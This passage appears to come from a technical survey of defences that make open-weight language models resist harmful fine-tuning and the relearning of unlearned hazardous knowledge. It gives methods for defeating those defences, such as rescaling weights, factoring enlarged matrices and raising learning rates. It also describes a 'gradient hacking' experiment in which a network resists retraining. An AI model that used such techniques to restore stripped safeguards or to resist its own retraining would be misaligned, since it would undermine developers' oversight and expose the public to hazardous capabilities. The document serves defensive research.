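| BeaverTails, also used in the simulations | 56.0 | 57.4 | 18.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4 | 68.2 | 37.1 |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1 | 77.7 | 71.4 |

The simulated attack was only 15% as long as the real one, but it helped a great deal when the attacker's data came from the same source as the simulation's. When the attacker used Toxic-DPO instead, the benefit almost vanished, although PATCHER still reduced harmful answers somewhat on two other sets of prompts (from 25.2% to 15.7%, and from 71.1% to 57.3%).

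PATCHER gave little protection with 50 simulated fine-tuning steps. Protection improved steadily up to 300 steps, after which the gains shrank. PATCHER also kept its advantage over the other methods as the real attack became longer, which partly answers Zloczower and colleagues. But its protection weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and its main test used 200 harmful examples, compared with 9,000 in Zloczower and colleagues' test.

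PATCHER was also tested against attacks chosen to work better against it. In the main test, about 21% of answers were harmful, averaged over the three sets of prompts. Changing only the optimiser raised this to 44.9% in one case and lowered it to 4.0% in another. A moderately higher learning rate weakened the defence, and with LoRA at that rate more than 60% of answers were harmful, though the other defences did even worse. The defence also had a drawback for honest users who used LoRA at the lower rate. They scored 16.6% or 20.0% on mathematics problems, depending on the size of the adapters, compared with 29.6% after full fine-tuning.

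The size of the improvement also depends on the grader. The main results use Qwen3-Max, which judged an average of about 51% of answers harmful for ordinary refusal training and 21% for PATCHER. Four other models graded the same experiment and all ranked PATCHER first, but by a much smaller margin. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, the figures were 21.6% and 16.9%. Across these four graders, PATCHER removed about a quarter of the harmful answers, compared with well over half under Qwen3-Max. One student labelled a sample by hand and mostly agreed with Qwen3-Max, so the larger estimate could still be right.

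### Training against a learned attacker

PATCHER extends the simulated attack but leaves the defender to choose its data, optimiser and learning rate. Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026), in *AntiDote*, replace the simulated fine-tuning with a second neural network that learns to attack. The network reads the model's activations on a harmful prompt and outputs a small LoRA change to the weights. Training alternates between the two sides:

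1. Train the attacking network so that, with its change applied, the model prefers a harmful answer to a safe one.
2. Freeze that network and train the model to prefer the safe answer even with the change applied.
3. Alongside step 2, train the model on ordinary tasks without the change, so that it stays useful.

The attacker network adapts as the model improves, so the defender does not need to list attacks. The whole calculation is also differentiable, which lets the method avoid the first-order approximation. But the exact gradient describes how the model responds to this network, which may never produce changes like those that fine-tuning reaches through many gradient steps on data. The network can also make a different change for every prompt, while a real attacker needs one set of weights that works for all prompts. These differences could make the network stronger than a real attacker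 in some respects and weaker in others.

Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models with up to 27 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on data that was 20% harmful. On Llama-3.1-8B, 5.9% of answers were then harmful with AntiDote, compared with 38.1% after ordinary refusal training. On the largest model, the figures were 9.8% and 44.2%. In nearly every case, general accuracy was at least as good as with the other methods.

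Booster scored 8.8% on Llama-3.1-8B in the same test, and on one of the ten models it did slightly better than AntiDote. Yet Booster gave almost no protection in TamperBench, or on the same Llama model in the attacks by Zloczower and colleagues. Neither group tested AntiDote, and since Booster did well in the first test but failed against these attacks, we can't tell from that test whether AntiDote would survive them. We also can't tell from the comparison with 52 other attacks, many of which are prompts. In that comparison, Booster and TAR did marginally better than AntiDote against some prompts that bury a harmful request in harmless text. Sanyal and colleagues think their attacking network detects unusual activations and misses requests that make the model's internal state look normal.

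### Raising the attacker's cost

A defence might be worth having even if a determined attacker can break it. Henderson and colleagues aimed to make harmful use harder, and Qi and colleagues accept that some defences may do this on average, but they want the claims made for a defence to be clearly limited. Their example is the TL-15 burglary rating, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

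To give a defence such a rating, someone would have to measure how much extra work it causes. If one run succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker needs $1/p$ runs on average, so a defence that blocks four runs out of five multiplies the work by five. In the re-test of TAR, five runs of 1,000 steps were enough for each of the repeated attacks. TamperBench used 40 trials per attack. Both are small amounts of work compared with pretraining. The first person to succeed does most of the extra work, because they can publish the modified weights for everyone else.

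The argument is stronger when someone other than the attacker controls the training. A company that sells fine-tuning can limit the number of steps and screen the data, so the weak attack in TamperBench is a reasonable model of what a customer could do. On both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B, harmfulness after that attack started at 0.56, and tuning Booster's settings reduced it to 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.41 for the Llama model. Tuning TAR's settings reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

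Defences can also help honest users, since even harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals. After the two harmless attacks in TamperBench, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness of 0.35. A defence called CRL, which trains the model to keep its internal representations of harmful and harmless text apart, reduced this to 0.26 with almost no loss of ability, although it made no difference to the average under malicious attacks. Booster reduced ability more, lowering the same model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 14 points with its default settings and by 8 after tuning.

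## Which directions in weight space govern recovery

Most of the published defences have failed in independent tests. A developer who knew which layers or directions in weight space make a behaviour easy to bring back could target them, instead of leaving an outer loop to find them. Meta-gradients could in principle identify them. Several research groups have studied this less directly, through the curvature of the loss.

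### The meta-gradient as a measurement

A meta-gradient has one entry for each parameter, so sorting parameters by the size of their entries would rank them by their effect on recovery. To compare whole layers, one could take the length of the part of the meta-gradient that belongs to each layer $\ell$:

$$s_\ell=\big\lVert\nabla_{\theta_\ell}\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta_K)\big\rVert$$

This is the fastest rate at which a small change to that layer alone can raise the harmful loss that remains after $K$ steps.

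This ranking can pick out parameters that an ordinary gradient misses, such as $b$ in the two-parameter example. A parameter with a large meta-gradient and almost no ordinary gradient affects recovery without affecting the model's present outputs. The calculation has to include second derivatives, because the first-order approximation can miss these parameters.

The ranking would hold only for the simulated attack's data, optimiser, learning rate and length. It would also depend on the coordinates used to express the weights, and it describes only small changes to them. If an ability is spread over millions of parameters, each might have only a tiny entry in the meta-gradient. The obvious check is to change the top-ranked parameters, repeat the attack, and compare the result with that of an equally large change to randomly chosen parameters.

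Zhang and colleagues used exact meta-gradients to change a language model's weights, but did not use them to rank the weights. Research on curvature provides only indirect evidence because it explains why some changes should be easier to reverse than others, but does not measure how much each parameter affects recovery.

### Why steep directions recover fastest

Suppose that unlearning has moved the weights a distance $e_0$ along some direction, away from a point where the harmful loss is lowest. If the loss is quadratic with curvature $\lambda$ in that direction, each attack step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance by $1-\eta\lambda$, the same factor that appears in the meta-gradient. After $K$ steps, the distance is

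$$e_K=(1-\eta\lambda)^K e_0\approx e^{-\eta\lambda K}e_0$$

Higher curvature therefore means a faster reversal.

But a change that survives the attack does not necessarily keep the harmful loss high. The table shows what happens to a displacement of 1 in three directions after 100 steps of size 0.01.

| Curvature | Displacement left | Harmful loss before attack | Harmful loss after attack | Meta-gradient |
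|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.6% | 2.5 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.25 | 0.092 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.005 | 0.0049 | 0.0098 |

The attack erases the change in the steepest direction. It leaves the change in the flattest direction almost intact, but that change barely raised the loss. The most useful direction for a defender has a curvature of about $1/(2\eta K)$, which is 0.5 here. If the attacker trains ten times as long, the best curvature is a tenth as large. In this simple model, an outer loop that simulates a short attack therefore favours changes that a longer attack will reverse.

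A change to the weights can be both lasting and effective if the attacker's data differ from the data that matter to the defender. The loss on the attacker's examples may be flat in a direction where the loss on other harmful knowledge is steep. Training on the attacker's examples would then leave the other knowledge suppressed.

### Dominant and minor components

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* applies this kind of reasoning to a model's activations. The researchers recorded the outputs of the feed-forward blocks in Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set, then used principal component analysis to find the directions $v_1,v_2,\dots$ in which the outputs vary most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variance, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

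Let $h_o$ be an activation in the original model, $h_u$ the same activation after unlearning, and $h_r$ the activation after relearning. The researchers measured how much of the change along component $k$ the attack reversed:

$$R_k=\frac{\langle h_u-h_r,\,v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle}$$

A value of 1 means that the attack completely reversed the change. With gradient ascent as the unlearning method, most of the change was along the dominant components, where the attack often reversed more than 90% of it. The attack reversed much less of the change along the minor components. The pattern was the same for other unlearning methods, for LoRA, and for forget sets a quarter of the size.

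Two theorems offer an explanation. If $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the activations along component $k$, the first theorem predicts the size of the change that unlearning makes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle h_u-h_o,\,v_k\rangle^2\big]\propto\sigma_k^2+O(\tau^2)$$

where $\tau^2$ is a small noise term. The second predicts how much of that change $T$ relearning steps reverse:

$$R_k\approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

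with $c$ a positive constant. If an attack reverses 90% of the change in one component in 10 steps, it reverses only about 2% in a component with a hundredth of the variance. Reaching 90% there would take 1,000 steps.

Both results rest on strong assumptions. They assume that the network is linear in its weights, which is reasonable only for small changes, and that an update on any one text shifts the activations on every other text in the same simple way. The gradients must also vary mainly along the same directions as the activations, and for the second theorem the attacker's data must share the forget set's dominant directions. The first proof adds up the updates as if they were independent random steps and treats the average gradient as negligible, which would be wrong if unlearning pushed consistently in one direction.

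The second proof asserts the recovery rate without deriving it in full. The missing link is curvature. For a layer that multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix $W$, consider changing $W$ by a small multiple of $wu^{\top}$, where $u$ is a direction among the inputs and $w$ a direction among the outputs. The output then changes by an amount proportional to $u\cdot a$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the output, the curvature along this change is roughly

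$$\lambda\approx\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot a)^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot g)^2\big]$$

A weight change that acts on strongly active inputs therefore tends to have high curvature, and further training reverses it quickly.

### Filtering the updates or the loss

Sondej and Yang's CIR, the successor to MUDMAN, fits this formula well. An ordinary unlearning step on one token changes $W$ by a multiple of $g\,a^{\top}$. According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, CIR first removes common directions from both vectors:

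$$\Delta W=-\eta\,(P_g\,g)(P_a\,a)^{\top}$$

$P_a$ and $P_g$ are the filters. If the directions they remove are also the steepest ones for the attacker's data, only low-curvature changes remain, and relearning takes longer to undo them. CIR was originally meant to avoid disrupting representations that many texts share, and this interpretation came later. It depends on how well CIR's filters align with the attacker's steep directions, which the experiments do not measure.

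Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) instead changes the loss. Before computing it, MCU removes the average activation and the top principal components from every activation $h$:

$$P_\perp(h)=h-\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\langle h,v_k\rangle v_k$$

where $v_0$ is the direction of the average and $m$ is the number of directions removed. The unlearning loss then acts only on what is left. In the main experiments that loss was either RMU or MLP Breaking, which pushes the output of each feed-forward block to be perpendicular to its original value.

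The researchers made the model unlearn a set of facts, fine-tuned it on 80% of them, and tested it on the other 20%, much as Deeb and Roger had done. They used 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions from WMDP, and a set of dated events from the twentieth century. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, that the model assigned to the correct answer for the held-out facts after the fine-tuning attack. SAM is a method that steers training towards weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly.

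| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Dated events |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning or attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |

CIR made by far the largest difference. MCU alone lowered the scores by only one to four points, though it helped more when combined with CIR. SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity. With CIR and MCU together, MMLU accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the original 65.1%.

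These results are evidence against the simplest version of the spectral account, in which unlearning is fragile because it changes the dominant components. Models trained with CIR also changed mostly along the dominant components of their activations, yet they resisted relearning far better than models trained without it. CIR filters the weight update, so the curvature of the weight change may matter more than where the change appears in the activations. This would also explain why MCU has little effect on its own, since it constrains the layer's output but leaves the strongly active inputs in place.

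Another experiment gives better evidence that the dominant directions matter. Starting from MLP Breaking with CIR, the researchers removed the top directions, the same number of directions from further down the list, or random ones. Removing the top directions helped, lowering the score after the attack to 31.6% in cybersecurity and 26.4% in biology. The scores were 36.9% and 29.3% with directions from further down the list removed, and 37.6% and 29.7% with random ones removed, which is almost the same as with CIR alone.

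The advantage also remained when the researchers compared models that had forgotten about equally well. At a score of about 24% before the attack, models with MCU scored 32.6% on cybersecurity afterwards, compared with 38.9% for models without it. In biology, the scores afterwards were 25.4% with MCU and 29.6% without. But the models with MCU had needed more unlearning steps (208 instead of 96 in cybersecurity, and 231 instead of 154 in biology), so longer training may account for some of the gain.

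Leaving the average activation out of the removed directions raised the biology score after the attack to 35.4%, which is worse than CIR without MCU, but made almost no difference in cybersecurity. The theorems concern variation around the average, so they do not explain these results. The biology differences are also uncertain because they rest on only about 29 questions (a fifth of 144), and the tables give no margins of error.

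Other models showed the same general benefit. On Qwen3-8B, adding MCU to CIR lowered the score after relearning from 41.7% to 36.4% in cybersecurity and from 35.5% to 26.1% in biology. Another attack trained the unlearned Llama model to reproduce the original model's activations. It reached 35.8% in cybersecurity and 31.8% in biology with CIR alone, and 28.7% and 28.0% with MCU added. This attack is a useful test of whether the missing information can be rebuilt from related facts, although someone who already had the original model would not need it.

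The tests therefore measure how hard it is to recover facts that the attacker does not have. The researchers argue that dominant components carry features shared across a subject, while minor ones carry details of particular examples. Training on one set of facts gives a consistent signal about the shared features but not about the details of another set. An attacker who trains directly on the missing facts would get a consistent signal about those details, so these results do not show how long such an attack would take.

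### Relearning convergence delay

The recovery ratio describes separate directions. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, propose a single number for the whole model. They add up the excess error over the entire course of relearning:

$$\mathrm{RCD}=\int_0^\infty\big[\Phi(\theta_t)-\Phi(\theta^*)\big]\,dt$$

Here $\Phi$ is the error on the forget set, $\theta_t$ the weights after relearning for time $t$, and $\theta^*$ the weights at which relearning ends. In practice, the measure uses a finite number of training steps. Unlike recovery time, it needs no threshold, but a model with a very high initial error can get a large value even if it recovers quickly.

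For gradient descent on a convex loss, which has a single valley, they prove that

$$0\le\mathrm{RCD}\le\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\lambda_{\min}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\theta_u)-\mathcal{L}(\theta^*)\big]$$

$\theta_u$ denotes the unlearned weights, and the condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature at $\theta_u$, $\lambda_{\max}$, to the smallest, $\lambda_{\min}$. The analysis assumes that relearning reaches the same optimum from every starting point, that the condition number falls throughout training, and that the step size is $1/\lambda_{\max}$. Large neural networks have non-convex losses. They also tend to have many nearly flat directions, which make the condition number very large and the bound too loose to be informative.

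Tran and Woo use the bound to design an unlearning method that raises the loss on the forget set while repeatedly shrinking the weights and mixing in random noise, which they expect to increase the condition number. Yet a higher upper bound does not guarantee a longer delay. In the quadratic model above, with small steps, a displacement $e_0$ contributes about $e_0^2/(4\eta)$ to the total whatever the curvature, because the loss in a steeper direction starts higher but falls proportionally faster. Over unlimited time, the measure then depends only on how far the weights are from the relearned solution.

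The results were mixed. On image classifiers, the method gave long delays while staying close to a model retrained without the forget set. One older method, SalUn, also gave long delays. But when 30% of the training images were to be forgotten, SalUn's accuracy on the remaining images was only 56.9%, compared with 93.0% for the retrained model, so its delay may partly reflect general damage to the model.

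On Stable Diffusion, the results contradicted the theory. Tran and Woo added their method to ESD and SalUn, two existing ways of removing sexual content. The delay fell from 538.0 to 517.2 with ESD and from 530.4 to 506.5 with SalUn, so the models relearned slightly faster, although they produced fewer nude images before relearning. Tran and Woo suggest that using Adam instead of plain gradient descent caused the reversal, but they did not isolate its effect.

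### How harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals

Curvature may also explain why harmless fine-tuning quite often weakens a model's refusals. The effect is surprising because, as Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, a random change to a very large model should almost never affect a small set of sensitive directions. If safety depended on 100 directions out of a billion, on average only a ten-millionth of a random update's squared length would lie in them.

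Their explanation is that fine-tuning can start at a right angle to the sensitive directions and then bend towards them. In a simple example, two weights, $x$ and $y$, both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is $-x+cxy$, and safety depends only on $y$, with a loss of $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$. The gradient on $y$ is zero at the start, but training moves $x$ to about $t$ after time $t$, which creates a gradient of about $ct$ on $y$. This moves $y$ to about $-ct^2/2$. The safety loss is then about $\lambda c^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies it by 16.

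In the general case, $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly small weight changes alter the model's safe answers. $P$ projects onto its $d$ most sensitive directions, $g$ is the fine-tuning gradient, and $H$ is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss. What Springer and colleagues call the Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

1. Almost all the sensitivity lies in the $d$ directions, each with curvature of at least $\lambda$.
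2. The gradient barely points into them at first, so $\lVert Pg\rVert\le\varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path towards them, so $\lVert F^{1/2}PHg\rVert\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

From these conditions they derive two bounds for a displacement $\Delta\theta$ after time $t$, where $\Delta u$ is the loss of safety:

$$\Delta u\ge\tfrac12\lVert F^{1/2}P\Delta\theta\rVert^2-O(\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^3),\qquad \lVert F^{1/2}P\Delta\theta\rVert\ge\tfrac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\varepsilon t-O(t^3)$$

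Combining the leading terms gives a loss of $\gamma^2t^4/8$, as in the example. Springer and colleagues write the law as proportional to $\lambda\gamma^2t^4$, although their formal definition of $\gamma$ already includes the curvature.

The bounds as stated do not quite prove the law. The displacement grows in proportion to $t$, so the error term in the first bound can be of order $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ early in training. A sharper estimate might fix this. The main derivation also assumes that the released model already gives exactly the ideal answers on safety data. More importantly, the theorems depend on the three conditions, which have to be checked by measurement for each model and dataset.

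The experiments partly support the first condition. Springer and colleagues compressed the gradients from 100 safe answers to 4,096 dimensions, used them to estimate the Fisher matrix for each weight matrix, and found that a few directions dominated. But if each answer contributes one gradient, the estimate can have at most 100 nonzero directions, so some of this concentration comes from the small sample.

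They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, and used the Fisher matrix to compute an overlap score, which measures how far each run had moved the weights in sensitive directions. A language model graded the answers to 520 harmful prompts on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5. After full fine-tuning of the Llama model, the average grade was 1.4 to 1.8 for three harmless datasets, 3.7 for bad medical advice and 4.5 for openly harmful examples. The overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones. It failed on a selection of 100 ordinary instructions that raised harmfulness to 3.7, and it did not clearly track harmfulness when the fine-tuning used LoRA.

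The score uses the change in weights after fine-tuning, so it can be used to assess a finished run but not to predict the outcome from the dataset alone. It also doesn't test whether fine-tuning bends towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues think the second derivatives needed for that test take too much compute. This is true of the full Hessian, but the third condition needs only the product $Hg$, which takes far less. Measuring $Hg$ for several datasets would show whether the proposed mechanism occurs in practice.

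They also call the erosion of safety unavoidable, which is too strong a claim for their data. The Llama model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or school mathematics.

### Training a model to learn more from one step

Training a model to learn faster can test whether a few directions can control malleability. On a task built from Wikitext, the rank-one change to the starting weights that Zhang and colleagues tested on SQuAD also worked as well as an unrestricted change. It raised accuracy after one gradient step from 29.1% to 37.5%, while the unrestricted change raised it to 37.2%.

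A matrix with 2,048 rows and columns has about 4.2 million entries, but a rank-one change takes only 4,096 numbers to define. Large differences in malleability can therefore come from small, highly structured changes. The result doesn't show which layers mattered, because the researchers changed the weight matrices together. It also doesn't show that the rank-one solution is unique.

The improvement was specific to the task and to the form of the update, so the directions that make a model learn quickly depend on what it has to learn and how. Meta-training on Wikitext hardly improved learning on SQuAD, where accuracy after one step was 47.8% or 48.0%, depending on the procedure, compared with 47.3% without meta-training. A model meta-trained to learn from one passage scored 57.2% after learning one, but only 39.6% when it had to learn 16, below the ordinary model's 42.6%.

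Further fine-tuning on SQuAD reduced the Wikitext result from 37.2% to 34.8%, so about 70% of the gain remained. Malleability can therefore persist through some later training, at least when that training has a different purpose.

A rank-one change may be enough to speed up learning but far too small to make a model resistant. The outer loop can speed up learning by finding one fast route to the answer, but a defender has to block every fast route that an attacker might find.

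### A small network that resists retraining

A very small network can be made almost impossible to retrain, but only by removing nearly all of its ability to learn. Pope (2021), in *Meta learning to gradient hack*, looked for starting weights that make a four-layer network output the constant 1 and keep doing so when it is trained to output $\sin(x)$. Pope simulated training runs of 70 to 120 steps and differentiated through each whole run to update the starting weights, repeating this 100,000 times.

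An ordinary network began to follow the sine curve within 10 steps. The meta-trained network's output stayed flat for all 70 steps, but its height fell from about 1.68 to about 1. The outer loop had not protected the final bias, the constant added to the output. Instead, it had set the bias high enough that the attack would lower it to the target. With absolute error as the loss and a learning rate of 0.01, an output above the whole curve falls by 0.01 per step, or 0.70 in 70 steps, which is close to the observed drop. A longer attack would push the constant below 1, so the network resists learning the shape of the curve but not a change in height.

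The network's enormous weights, some above 100,000, did not explain its resistance. Pope first thought they did, because they would make each step too small to matter, but the network still did not learn the curve after a penalty on large weights brought them back to a nearly normal size. It also did not learn the curve with an optimiser that changes weights by relative amounts, or after 10,000 steps at a learning rate 10,000 times higher.

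A commenter suggested that the activation functions had become saturated. Pope inspected the network and found that every input to the last set of ReLU units was negative. The units therefore output zero for every $x$, and no gradient reached the weights before them. The attacker could train only the final bias, whereas a dormant circuit might be switched back on by training other weights.

This protection works because the network ignores its input. The commenter predicted that it could protect only a constant function, since any part of the network that passes information forward also passes gradients back. Pope agreed and began the reverse experiment, trying to make a network that outputs $\sin(x)$ and resists training towards a constant, but did not report a result.

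## Same outputs, different ease of retraining

Two sets of weights can compute exactly the same function and still learn at very different speeds. In the earlier two-parameter model, multiplying $b$ by 20 and dividing $a$ by 20 leaves the product $ab$ unchanged but moves the model from its slow point $(0,\,0.1)$ to its fast point $(0,\,2)$. At a step size of 0.1, retraining takes 31 updates from the slow point and 2 from the fast point.

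A change like this is a function-preserving rescaling, and large networks allow many of them. In a ReLU network, one can multiply all the weights leading into a neuron by a positive number and divide the weights leading out of it by the same number. In a transformer, each attention head computes a query vector for one token and key vectors for others, and uses only the dot products between them. Multiplying the queries and dividing the keys by the same number leaves every dot product unchanged.

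A meta-gradient defence may produce a version of a model that is slow to retrain, even though other versions with the same outputs are fast to retrain. An attacker can get a fast version by rescaling the model before fine-tuning it, which requires no data or training. In the two-parameter example, the outer loop lowers $b$ to slow the attacker down, and the attacker can undo this with one multiplication.

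### How rescaling changes gradient descent

Suppose an invertible matrix $A$ rescales the weights without ever changing the loss, so that $\mathcal{L}(A\theta)=\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for every $\theta$. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(A\theta)=A^{-\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the transpose of the inverse of $A$. An attacker who starts from the rescaled weights $\theta'=A\theta$ takes ordinary steps $\theta'\leftarrow\theta'-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta')$. To express these steps in the original coordinates, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues multiply both sides by $A^{-1}$:

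$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,A^{-1}A^{-\top}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta)$$

Training the rescaled model is therefore the same as training the original one with every gradient multiplied by $A^{-1}A^{-\top}$, which is called a preconditioner. Unless $A$ is a rotation or reflection, the preconditioner lengthens or shortens the attacker's steps in some directions.

In the example, $A$ multiplies $a$ by $1/20$ and $b$ by 20, so the preconditioner multiplies the gradient on $a$ by 400 and divides the gradient on $b$ by 400. The attacker's step size of 0.1 becomes 40 for $a$. From $(0,\,0.1)$, one step takes $a$ to 4 and the output to 0.4, the same output as after the first update from $(0,\,2)$.

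The formula holds for a whole run of plain gradient descent, but other optimisers respond differently. Adam's first step moves each weight that has a nonzero gradient by about the learning rate, however large the gradient is. In the example, rescaling makes Adam's first update move the output 20 times as far, against 400 times for plain gradient descent. If the attacker freezes the rescaled weights and trains only the others, the rescaling doesn't change the gradients of the weights being trained.

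### Slowing down all training

A developer can also use rescaling as a defence. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes one such defence, convergence-rate control, which makes the loss so steep in a few directions that an attacker has to take tiny steps in every direction.

For gradient descent, a safe step size is one divided by the largest curvature. If that curvature is 5, the attacker can use a step size of 0.2 and halve the distance to the minimum along a direction of curvature 0.5 in about 7 updates. If the defender raises the largest curvature to 50,000, the safe step size falls to 0.00002 and the same progress takes about 69,000 updates.

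Computing the curvature of a large model is difficult, so Rosati, Zeng and colleagues control it through the singular values of the weight matrices. These are the factors by which a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A product of three weights, $abc$, shows the connection. Its second derivative with respect to $a$ and $c$ is $b$, so enlarging $b$ increases the curvature that involves the other two. For a block of the Hessian with the form $XBZ$, where $B$ is a weight matrix, they prove that

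$$\sigma_1(H)\ \ge\ \sigma_r(X)\,\sigma_1(B)\,\sigma_s(Z)\,\cos\varphi_1\cos\varphi_2$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the largest singular value, $r$ and $s$ can be any positions in the lists of singular values, and the two angles measure how well the matrices line up. If the matrices line up badly, the cosines are close to zero and the bound is weak.

The SpecDef algorithm enlarges the largest singular values of a few weight matrices and inserts an extra matrix next to each of those matrices to cancel the change. The model's outputs stay the same apart from rounding. Processing ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

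The main test used a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had already been trained with another method to unlearn hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions above 60% within 20 to 120 updates, depending on the learning rate. With strong enough SpecDef settings, every run diverged almost at once and ended at or below chance. Before fine-tuning, SpecDef changed scores on general benchmarks by about one point at most. Fine-tuning with three optimisers that estimate curvature or adjust for the shape of the weight matrices also failed against SpecDef's strongest settings.

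SpecDef blocks harmless fine-tuning as well as harmful fine-tuning. A weak version can help an attacker, because it enlarges the gradients without making them unusable. On the 20-billion-parameter model, a LoRA attack took 580 updates without the defence and about 16 with the weak version, although some runs with the weak version diverged.

The theoretical guarantee also does not establish a minimum attack time. It relies on standard convergence theorems, which give a number of updates that is sufficient for any loss with a given maximum curvature. This number grows with the curvature, but fine-tuning a particular network may take fewer updates.

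Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also prove that an attacker can reverse the defence. The attacker splits each enlarged matrix into a product of $k$ matrices, which reduces a largest singular value of $M$ to $M^{1/k}$. With $k=3$, a value of one million falls to 100. This adds at most $(k-1)n$ layers to a network with $n$ layers, so the model grows only in proportion to $k$. In a test on a model with 360 million parameters, reversing the strongest version of the defence increased memory use from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who recognises the inserted matrices could also merge them with their neighbours.

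Under common assumptions about networks and data, a defender can raise the curvature without limit only by enlarging the weight matrices. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues conclude that convergence-rate control can prevent accidents but can't provide security against a capable attacker. Their proof covers defences that make the loss steeper, but not those that make the harmful loss flat, which may be how most existing defences work.

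### What existing defences change in the weights

The measured singular values of several defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including TAR and RepNoise, closely matched the original model's, and no matrix had a largest singular value above about 15. Unlike SpecDef, these defences therefore do not work by enlarging spectral norms.

At the start of attacks, the defended models often had larger gradients than the undefended one. When RepNoise and two unlearning methods resisted, the gradients then became small and the loss stopped changing. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the activations on harmful text line up with directions that the weight matrices barely stretch. The loss on that text would then be almost flat, while other losses would keep their normal curvature. This resembles the two-parameter model with a small $b$.

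If so, a mild rescaling that increases the curvature should remove the resistance. The researchers applied one that left the outputs unchanged and repeated the fine-tuning attack. Each run stopped when accuracy on WMDP's biology questions passed 60%, when the model diverged, or after about 510 updates.

| Model | Original weights: updates | Original weights: final accuracy (%) | Rescaled: updates | Rescaled: final accuracy (%) |
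|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 | 60.8 | 20 | 63.1 |
| RepNoise | 510 | 45.9 | 26 | 63.0 |
| RMU | 510 | 57.3 | 23 | 61.8 |
| TAR | 510 | 30.2 | 70 | 51.0 |
| GradDiff | 510 | 40.9 | 196 | 60.9 |
| NPO | 510 | 55.3 | 73 | 61.6 |
| NPO with SAM | 510 | 41.2 | 70 | 61.0 |
| SimNPO | 510 | 51.8 | 56 | 62.5 |

All seven defences withstood the original attack, and six of them failed after the rescaling. The TAR result is less clear because at least one run diverged.

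The table fits the flatness explanation but does not establish it. Rescaling also made the undefended model learn five times as fast, so part of the effect came from the attacker taking larger steps. In a separate test without rescaling, raising the learning rate fivefold had a similar effect. RepNoise, for example, had withstood 510 updates but now failed after 40. The original attack may simply have used too low a learning rate. Under either explanation, the resistance depended on how the attacker's step size matched the weights.

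### Recovery without any information

Developers who filter data or unlearn knowledge often hope that a model with no information about a subject will be slow to learn it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues show that the absence of information can't guarantee this by itself. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another and is zero only if the two are independent. For filtering, the two quantities are the harmful dataset and the trained weights. For unlearning, they are the correct answer $Y$ and the model's internal representation $Z$:

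$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-\inf_q\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Y\mid Z)\big]$$

$H(Y)$ is the loss of a guesser who knows only how common each answer is, and the other term is the lowest loss that any decoder $q$ of the representation can achieve. If the mutual information is zero, no decoder can beat the guesser. This is a stricter standard than making the probes described earlier fail, since they test only one kind of classifier.

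The argument begins with rescaling, which leaves this information unchanged but can change the recovery time. Suppose someone proves that every model with a given amount of information takes at least $B$ updates to recover. The proof has to hold for all rescaled versions of a model, so $B$ can't be larger than the recovery time of the fastest one:

$$B\ \le\ \inf_{g}\ \tau^{\epsilon}(T_g\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

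where $T_g$ ranges over the allowed rescalings. In the two-parameter model with $a=0$ and any nonzero $b$, the attacker can rescale $b$ to $\sqrt{10}$ or its negative. One update at a step size of 0.1 then takes the output to exactly 1, so $B$ is at most 1.

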